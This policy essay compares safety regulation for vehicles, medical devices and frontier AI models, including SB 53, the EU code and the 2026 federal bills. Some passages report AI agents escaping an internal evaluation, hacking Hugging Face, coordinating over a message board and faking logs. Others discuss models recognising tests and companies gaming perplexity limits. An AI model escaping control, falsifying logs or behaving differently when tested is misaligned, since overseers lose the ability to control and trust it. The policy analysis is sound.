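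Like the state laws, the code calls for a framework with risk thresholds and safeguards. It goes further by naming four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, the provider must also send the EU's AI Office a report on that model. The report must justify the provider's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and describe conditions under which the justification would fail.

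| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required | Not required | No separate duty |
| Limit on a model's risk | No release at "unreasonable risk" | Whatever the developer's framework sets | Whatever the developer's framework sets | The provider must find the risk acceptable and justify this |
| Outside check | Annual audit | The developer describes its use of third parties | The developer describes its use of third parties | Independent evaluation of most models |
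| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

SB 1047's percentage-based penalties applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the penalty for a first such violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

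### Why a framework is not a safety case

A framework states in advance how a company will make decisions, but it doesn't have to argue that a particular model is safe, as a safety case must. Suppose a framework commits a company to adding safeguards before release if a model can give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. If the company finds that its new model can do this and adds a filter to block dangerous requests, it has followed its framework. A safety case would also have to show that the filter blocks enough of those requests, that users can't get around it by splitting one request into several harmless-looking ones, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

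SB 53's report on each model supplies some of the evidence for a safety case, but the company doesn't have to conclude that the model is safe enough. The EU code calls for that conclusion and the reasons for it, so its model report comes closest to a safety case.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four kinds of argument that a full safety case for an advanced AI system could use:

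- Inability: the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it won't try.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge the system safe.

Inability is the easiest argument to support with tests, but the strongest models are becoming too capable for developers to rely on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, points out that models have already found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. A developer of such a model can hardly argue that it is unable to hack.

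*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Tomek Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that works inside the company that built it and might try to smuggle out data. A team of testers makes the agent try as hard as it can to do so and measures how often the safeguards stop it. The safety argument depends on three claims: the testers brought out the model's full ability to steal data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the company's estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

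Each of these is hard to establish. By the rule of thumb used earlier for school buses, showing that an agent escapes in at most one run in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without an escape. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If agents can leave messages for one another, a thousand of them can escape using a method that one discovered, and 30,000 separate tests would not reveal this risk.

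There is no accepted way yet to provide evidence that a model is trustworthy. A model may recognise a test and behave better during it, and researchers can't reliably read its aims from its weights. Arguments that defer to AI advisers have the same problem, because someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy.

A law that demanded a complete safety case today would therefore either keep the most capable models off the market or lead regulators to accept weak arguments. It would be more realistic to require developers to set out the argument for each model and mark the parts that lack evidence.

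### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a violation, alleging that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), a reporter for Fortune, that it was "confident in our compliance". As of early December, no developer appears to have been penalized under SB 53.

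A much larger test came that summer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity exercise. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack. They also faked parts of their activity logs.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, one of its officials said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which fits the faked logs. But that clause excludes tests designed to bring out such deception and requires a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exclusion may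 not have applied, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill rather than honesty, but the state could still decide that the risk had not risen enough.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would probably have caught the incident. It covered loss of control that damaged property, and its deception clause did not mention increased catastrophic risk. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered it too. That bill's definition included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

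It is less clear that SB 1047's shutdown requirement would have stopped the attack. The agents were running on OpenAI's systems, so the requirement would have covered them, but someone would still have had to decide to shut them down. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the period examined by outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research. An annual audit might have helped more, if the auditor had asked what the company did with such warnings. The outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

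Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the reporting threshold is in the statute, so changing it requires another act. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened. Two members of Congress who had urged the 2024 veto, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they did not regret it, and Khanna prefers federal regulation.

Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a way of gathering evidence, since it lets companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their argument is good where officials can verify something. Developers must send that office summaries of the risks from internal use, but those summaries are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee,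 said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the hacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information." The suit also alleges deceptive safety claims, according to *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026). Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53. As with chatbots, the state's largest case seems to depend on older and broader law.

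### When a developer weakens its own promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

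The best argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may let less careful ones take the lead. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also adds regular risk reports and outside expert review of some of them, which makes it closer to a safety case than a promise to pause alone would be. Critics reply that a promise is of little use if the company drops it when competition makes it hard to keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise by an AI company worthless.

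SB 53 would not have prevented the change. Anthropic calls the policy "the voluntary framework we use" and keeps a separate document for compliance with the California law. Even if the pause had been in that document, the company could have removed it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change or accept the justification. The attorney general can then enforce only the weaker text.

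Anthropic's change log lists four further versions between April and July 2026. A company that learns something about its models should be able to revise its framework quickly, but SB 53 applies the same rule whether the company adds a stricter test or abandons a promise. Because the 30 days run from the change, a developer could drop a safeguard, release a model that the old framework would have blocked, and explain the change afterwards. Requiring notice before a developer weakens its framework would close that gap and still let it tighten its rules immediately.

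## The federal frontier AI bills of 2026: tests and limits set by a new regulator

Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework and can later weaken it. Three proposals in Congress would give some of those decisions to a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none had become law by early December 2026.

On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts outlined a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, whose discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

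A fourth text is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill itself fixes | A category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself; no binding safety standards | No release without approval | Developers' liability for unintended actions their models take against third parties | Harm thresholds, three causes of harm and a 72-hour deadline for warnings |
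| What the Commerce Department does | Oversees evaluations, which independent organisations carry out | Approves or refuses each advanced model, with testing by independent organisations | Sets safety standards, puts evaluators inside companies and may limit the growth of capabilities | Registers independent evaluators and takes cases to court |
| What the developer must show | The results of independent evaluation | Enough to win approval | That the model meets the government's standards | The results of periodic evaluations of the company and its models |
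| Ground for blocking a model | The government considers it dangerous | It has no approval, or the government considers it dangerous | The Commerce Secretary considers it unacceptably dangerous | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive | Some would lapse |

### What stands in for a required behaviour

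Published accounts of the four texts describe no behaviour that a model itself must show, whereas the SELF DRIVE Act has an item on school buses. The closest wording, in the SAFE AI Act draft, concerns how the developer works. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban AI research that runs without people.

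CAISI would still have to decide how much oversight counts as meaningful. If AI agents at a company propose 10,000 code changes a day and 20 engineers each spend eight hours a day reviewing them, each change gets just under a minute of review. The EU's standards committee faces much the same question about recruiters who have to confirm an AI system's rejections.

All four texts rely on evaluations rather than specifying behaviours. The timing of these evaluations matters because OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal evaluation last summer, so a licence to release the model would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model, even internally, but a model can escape during those tests. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia pushed to add containment wording to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley,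 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is another way to deal with unlisted behaviour. If developers have to pay for unintended actions their models take against third parties, Congress doesn't need to name those actions in advance. A company in Hugging Face's position could seek damages even if no rule covered how the agents got in. But liability works less well for the largest harms, because a developer can't pay out more than it has.

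### Who should do the testing

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act's approach argue that fixed rules become outdated. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases on the July version of the bill, he said, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

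The FDA's experience with device standards supports the first part of his argument. The second part is harder to apply to catastrophes, because they are rare. If a careless verifier approves ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year, there is a 90% chance that no disaster occurs that year. The verifier's record then looks as good as a careful competitor's.

Anthropic's draft lets AI companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a company could still replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one the following year. The evaluators would also not need a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

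The case for government standards rests on distrust of the companies. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the AI policy group ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding, government-written standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter doesn't name a bill, but the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what they asked for.

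Jacobs makes a similar argument for that bill, and adds that the bill can adapt as the technology changes. Maloy, its one Republican sponsor, stresses that companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). CAISI may not be able to hire enough capable evaluators, since the companies they would inspect want the same people.

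Before introducing his MONITOR Act, Schiff argued for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He points to Congress's failure to regulate social media and calls truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act's licensing scheme as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach.

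### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Anthropic's draft is the most exact of the four about when the government may act. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who find such a risk must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the department must then convince a court, which could halt the model for 45 days. The draft also sets thresholds of 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's, and $500 million in revenue.

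The harm thresholds resemble SB 53's, but California uses them to define the risks that a company must assess and write about, whereas here the government can intervene only if they are met. They specify the size of the harm, and only the word "imminent" addresses its probability.

Suppose evaluators estimate a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 1,000 people within a year. The possible death toll is 20 times the threshold, but a judge could easily decide that a 1% risk spread over a year isn't imminent. The list of causes, as Politico quotes it, also leaves out chemical weapons, which the EU code of practice covers.

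*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Hashim also fears that passing it would forestall stronger regulation. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June, but agreed to rewrite part of the text after the backlash.

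A better argument for involving a court is that a judge would make it harder for an administration to punish a company by declaring its model dangerous. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call the executive branch capricious and recall that Anthropic itself became a target earlier in the year. But this supports judicial review, which could also take place within days of an emergency order, while the model stays switched off.

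### From preemption to a federal floor

The main dispute over these bills has been preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, which Roll Call reported on in June (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

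Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the draft appeared, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would have preempted less state law than the draft. According to FAI, a think tank that supported the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

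Obernolte argued that developers need "clear rules of the road". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, with duties that vary by developer size. The driverless-car industry makes the same argument for the SELF DRIVE Act.

Trahan's November revision turned the federal rules into a minimum that states can exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, but Stanciuc reports that the company told critics this wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

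The difference could soon matter in California. On 18 November the state published a report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, that recommends giving it power to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself, and to order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says he will work with the legislature on the proposals from January, according to Hashim and colleagues. A federal floor would allow California to enact them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might have allowed the shutdown power, but it would have overridden any new audit rules that came with it.

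### Eighteen months

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passes. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

It is also a short time to write a good standard, and CAISI could easily miss its deadline. The EU's first AI Act standard took more than twice as long, even though it covers how companies are run, which is easier to specify than what a model does.

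The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, so for at least a year and a half the Secretary could stop a model without any federal safety standards to judge it against. That may be the right choice in an emergency, but companies would not know what counts as unacceptably dangerous.

Without waiting for Congress, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The MONITOR Act, like the vehicle bills, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

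### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test than a car

Whoever writes the tests will have problems that NHTSA doesn't. A carmaker can limit its system to certain roads and weather, which also limits what an examiner has to test, but a general-purpose model has no such boundary. A test plan with 100 subjects, 20 languages, ten software tools and ten kinds of user already has 200,000 combinations. Testing each one 3,000 times, as in the school-bus example, would take 600 million runs.

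The right behaviour also depends on who is asking. The same explanation of a software flaw can help a security team fix it or an attacker exploit it, so an examiner can't mark the answer without knowing the user's purpose. A car, by contrast, should stop for a school bus whoever the car is carrying. Some users will also try thousands of wordings until one gets past the model's safeguards, while pedestrians rarely try to trick a car.

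Developers can release new versions of a model faster than a regulator can test them. The FDA took almost nine months to clear the retinal-screening update. A company that released a model every three months would be three versions ahead by the end of such a review, and its latest model might behave quite differently from the one under test. Even an unchanged model can gain abilities when someone connects it to a new tool or lets many copies work together.

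Models also often recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suspecting a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in it. But if a model behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, and was suspicious that often, only 120 of 3,000 clean runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect anything. The upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use would then rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. A language model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, whose engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside the company, where they could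 avoid part of this problem by watching the model do ordinary work.

### Perplexity as a legal limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Such limits require a way to measure capability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

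A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. The perplexity would be the same if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Better predictions give a lower perplexity, so a law might require extra safeguards for any model whose perplexity on a specified text falls below a certain level.

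This has advantages for a regulator. Two laboratories testing the same model on the same text should get nearly identical results, which is close to what the Chrysler court required of vehicle tests. Nobody has to judge whether an answer was "appropriate". The model also isn't selecting actions during the test, so it matters less whether it can detect that it is being tested.

A rule based on perplexity would still have to measure it per character, because perplexity per token depends on how a model divides the text. Suppose two models give a 1,000-character passage the same overall probability, e^−400, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their predictions are equally good, yet their perplexities per token are 4.95 and 7.39. The regulator would also have to keep the test passages secret so that no company could train on them.

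Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results.

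Arithmetic supports the first objection. A 1,000-token solution to a mathematical problem may depend on one minus sign. Suppose one model gives the correct sign a probability of 1% and another gives it 90%. If they predict everything else equally well, their perplexities differ by less than half a percent, for example 5.00 and 4.98. The second model is far more likely to solve the problem, but a regulator comparing the two scores would hardly see a difference.

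A company could also make its model look weaker than it is. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 90% and two alternatives 5% each. The company could flatten these to 68% and 16% each, which raises the perplexity on that token from 1.11 to 1.47. A system that always picks the most likely token would still write the same text. An inspector with full access to the model could probably detect this trick, but subtler ones likely exist.

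The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious for a legal limit. This training can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company close to the limit would therefore have good reason to use more of it, and its models could become more capable while their perplexity stayed the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other and would both be subject to the chosen measure, so neither is a neutral judge of it. The SAFE AI Act draft would leave the choice to CAISI. Its wording covers growth in capabilities and "inputs to the development of frontier models", so CAISI could combine perplexity with tests on real tasks and a limit on computing power, and change the combination later. Computing power is harder to disguise than perplexity because it requires chips and electricity, but a fixed limit on it would restrain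 capabilities less each year as developers learned to get more from the same number of operations.

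## What the cases have in common and where they differ

None of the statutes and bills in the ten cases appears to set a permitted failure rate. Legislatures have specified behaviours, safety levels and response times, but they leave others to decide how often a machine may fail to meet them. The clearest permitted failure rate in any of the cases is in a European technical standard, which allows a one-in-a-million chance of a living microbe on a sterile device.

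The last column of the table counts the years from a legal mandate, or its nearest equivalent, to a requirement that companies can use.

| Case | What the statute fixes | Who supplies the detail | Who checks before use | How the text changes | Years to a usable requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's competencies | Standards must be practicable and in objective terms | NHTSA | The maker | Rulemaking | None after 10, counting from the 2016 list |
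| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | A list of competencies without pass marks | The maker; the Secretary may add more | The maker | A new act, or regulation | Not law |
| Great Britain's 2024 Act | A level of safety | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | The Secretary of State | A revised Statement, unless either House objects | About 3, if the scheme opens in late 2027 |
| UN vehicle rules | The treaty fixes mutual recognition of approvals | The forum in 2020; mostly the maker in 2026 | An approval authority | The forum adopts an amendment | 0.6 from adoption to entry into force |
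| California's permits | The need for a permit; response times for emergency crews | The maker, under the DMV's headings | The DMV | Rulemaking, or a new act for the response times | 1.8 for the duties to emergency crews |
| US medical devices | Risk classes and types of control | The FDA and makers | The FDA, for most new medium-risk devices | Rulemaking, or a notice recognising a standard | 21 to the first mandatory standard |
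| EU AI Act | General duties, such as "appropriate" accuracy | Standards committees | The provider or a notified body | A new edition, which the Commission cites | 3.4 to the first standard; none yet on accuracy |
| Companion chatbots | Some behaviours in full, such as reminders | The operator, for crisis protocols | Nobody | A new act | 0.2 in California |
| State frontier-model laws | Subjects that a framework must cover | The developer | The developer | The developer revises its framework | 0.3 in California |
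| Federal frontier bills | From approval before release to harm thresholds | A regulator or evaluators | A regulator or evaluators | Mostly the regulator's decision | Not law |

The figures in the last column are only roughly comparable, because the UN count starts when drafting ends and the EU count starts when the Commission asks for a standard. Five of the ten cases concern vehicles, so the ten are a poor sample of safety law in general.

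Even so, the two quickest cases, California's chatbot law and SB 53, both took effect about three months after the governor signed them because neither required anyone to agree on a pass mark. An operator needs only a timer to deliver the chatbot law's reminder every three hours, and SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework. The slowest cases needed an outside body to write measurable requirements for a wide range of products or situations.

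Some differences come from which agency already had jurisdiction. Traditionally, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license their operators, but Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* that automation blurs this division. A robotaxi is both vehicle and operator, so California's licensing agency reviews it in advance, while NHTSA does not.

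### When a precise rule repays its cost

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares the costs of precise and loose laws. A "rule" has its content fixed in advance, like a speed limit. A "standard" is an open duty, such as driving with reasonable care, whose content a court decides afterwards. A technical standard with a pass mark is therefore a rule in Kaplow's sense. Rules usually cost more to write, and open duties cost more each time someone interprets them. If a rule costs *D* more to write and saves *s* each time someone applies it, it repays the extra cost after *D*/*s* uses.

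US device law fits this well. The FDA's radiation standards took about 40 staff-years each to draft, or 68,000 hours at 1,700 hours a year. Between 1976 and 1982 the agency received 19,431 notices covering some 1,700 types of device, or about 11 per type, and spent about 20 hours on each notice. A standard that made review unnecessary would have saved the agency about 230 hours per type over those years, roughly a three-hundredth of the time needed to draft it. The agency therefore had little reason of its own to write standards. They may still have been worthwhile for society, because these figures leave out the makers' time and the injuries a standard might prevent.

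The FDA's eventual standard for electrode wires also fits. The agency took its test from one clause of an existing international standard, which made the rule easier to draft, and the rule applied to a very large number of wires. Cut-ins happen all day on motorways, so the UN's formula for them is used often. A separate formula for every situation a city robotaxi might meet would take far more work to write, and many of the formulas would seldom apply.

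School buses are a harder case for the theory. Robotaxis often meet them, which favours a precise rule, and state laws already specify when a driver must stay stopped. But NHTSA has no rule on how often a robotaxi may fail to stay stopped. Kaplow considers people deciding how to act and courts judging what they did. A regulator judging software before or after millions of trips also needs a limit on the failure rate.

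The rules on chatbot reminders only partly fit the pattern. They are easy to write and follow, but much of the work of making a good rule is finding out beforehand what it should require. Legislators largely skipped that step, and there is still little evidence that the reminders help.

A regulator that waits can also learn something about companies' costs from their early choices and set a better requirement later, according to *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014). But a company that is large relative to its market may adjust its conduct to influence that requirement, which it can't do with a rule fixed in advance. This is a serious concern for frontier AI, which has only a few leading developers. SB 1047 would have let courts compare a developer's precautions with its competitors', so the leading developers could have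 kept the courts' expectations low by all taking few precautions.

### Regulating through a company's own plans

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, study a process duty that requires companies to plan how to control their own risks. They argue that this duty makes most sense when results are costly to measure and companies differ too much for one design to suit them all. It works only if the regulator can judge the plans and, in most cases, whether companies carry them out.

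The UN's 2026 rules, California's permits and the FDA's request for infusion-pump safety cases broadly fit the first part of this argument, because the products vary and their worst failures are too rare or too poorly reported to count reliably. Retinal screening fits for the opposite reason, since its accuracy is easy to measure and the FDA therefore asks for accuracy figures.

The EU's AI standards fit Coglianese and Lazer's account less well. A laboratory can measure how accurately recruitment software ranks applicants, yet the first finished standard covers how the company is run. The mismatch probably arises because Coglianese and Lazer take the regulator's goal as given, whereas the standards committee also has to decide what level of accuracy is acceptable for different groups.

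SB 53 meets the conditions for a planning duty but gives no official the power to reject a weak framework. Coglianese and Lazer predict that companies in this position will tend to write plans that minimise their own costs.

Their model also shows why a company might avoid looking for hazards. Suppose a study has a 10% chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to the company. Its expected value is $100,000, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. If the study also has a 10% chance of uncovering a hazard that the regulator will make the company fix for $2 million, its expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company does better not to look. A regulator that makes developers fix the hazards revealed in their safety cases therefore also has to check how hard they searched.

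Food safety shows how difficult that can be. Since the 1990s, US rules have required meat and fish processors to identify the points where contamination could occur and set a limit for each. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but many lacked the training to judge a plan for controlling microbes. Officials at its two largest inspection offices said reviewing all the plans could take up to five more years. The FDA inspected fish processors once a year, and about half the time the chosen production line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the fish rules began, most processors' plans still did not comply.

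Those agencies had thousands of plants to cover. Far fewer companies build robotaxis or frontier models, so a regulator could realistically read every safety case before the system goes into use, as Canada has done with fish processors' plans. But each safety case would take much longer to read, and the reviewer would need rarer skills.

Plans may also need support from fixed limits. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can produce good results but are unlikely to be reliable enough to serve as the main form of environmental protection. The meat rules combined each plant's plan with limits on E. coli and salmonella. A vehicle regulator could similarly combine a safety case with a few compulsory tests.

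### What seems to decide the level

Neither theory explains all ten cases. Five features of the behaviour and its regulator help explain the remaining cases, though each feature has a clear exception.

Legislatures are more willing to put a behaviour in statute when an outsider can check it. California's 30-second limit for answering fire crews is an example. SB 1047's shutdown duty is an exception, because outsiders could have checked it too, but California's later law dropped it.

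It also helps if the wording will keep its meaning as technology changes, as the EU's "nudification" ban should. But California's SB 53 sets a narrow reporting threshold, and a state official said the Hugging Face hack did not meet it.

Frequent behaviours are more likely to get numerical limits, partly for Kaplow's reason and partly because engineers can collect enough examples to test them. The UN's cut-in formula is the best example. But California gives companies two minutes to pass on an emergency order for robotaxis to clear an area, even though such emergencies are rare, because uniformity mattered more than frequency in that case.

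Elected politicians often make the value choices, as they did with Britain's "careful and competent" driver standard. The EU has done nearly the opposite by leaving a standards committee to deal with accuracy gaps between men and women.

The last feature is whether the regulator has the staff to judge a safety case. The FDA fits this pattern because it has reviewers to question the safety cases it asks for, but the SELF DRIVE Act doesn't, because it would require a safety case without making NHTSA read it before sale. Staffing probably affects whether a safety case works more than whether a legislature asks for one.

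### What US agencies may still decide

Under the 1984 *Chevron* precedent, US federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then sets the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Goodson (2025) expects agencies with broadly worded statutes to keep wide latitude. The Salata Institute (2025) found that environmental statutes often delegate discretion in the ways the Court described.

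How Congress words the delegation therefore now matters more. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, propose that courts review a rule more lightly when it rests on a specific power, and interpret the statute independently when the agency relies only on a general power to make rules.

The SELF DRIVE Act would fare well under that approach because it gives the Secretary a specific power to "define, modify, or interpret" the competencies. If NHTSA used that power to define how a car must respond to an ambulance, a court would mainly ask whether the agency had good reasons. Without it, a judge might have to decide whether honking counts as a response. Courts would still decide the limits of NHTSA's authority, including whether a test is stated in "objective terms".

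The ruling interprets a federal statute on agency procedure, so it doesn't govern how California's courts review the DMV. Federal agencies can use private bodies, within limits. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telecoms subsidy scheme that a private company helped to run, partly because the federal agency kept the final decision. That is encouraging for bills that rely on independent evaluators, as long as officials keep control.

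Agencies face further limits when they incorporate a private technical standard by reference. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), the standard must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. To adopt a later edition, the agency must publish a notice, amend the Code of Federal Regulations and file a copy. Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference* (2013) discusses the legal bar on automatic updates and practices that can reduce its effect, such as keeping standards in guidance.

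Building law shows how quickly the text of a law can fall behind the standards it cites. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) concerns ten standards cited in a 2018 building code, which Philadelphia and other places had made law. Their publisher, ASTM, has since updated nine of them, but the 2018 code still refers to the old versions.

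ASTM sued a company called UpCodes for putting the ten standards online for free. A federal appeals court held that UpCodes would probably succeed in arguing fair use, since it was giving the public access to the law. The ruling was preliminary, and the court had too little evidence to judge how much income ASTM might lose.

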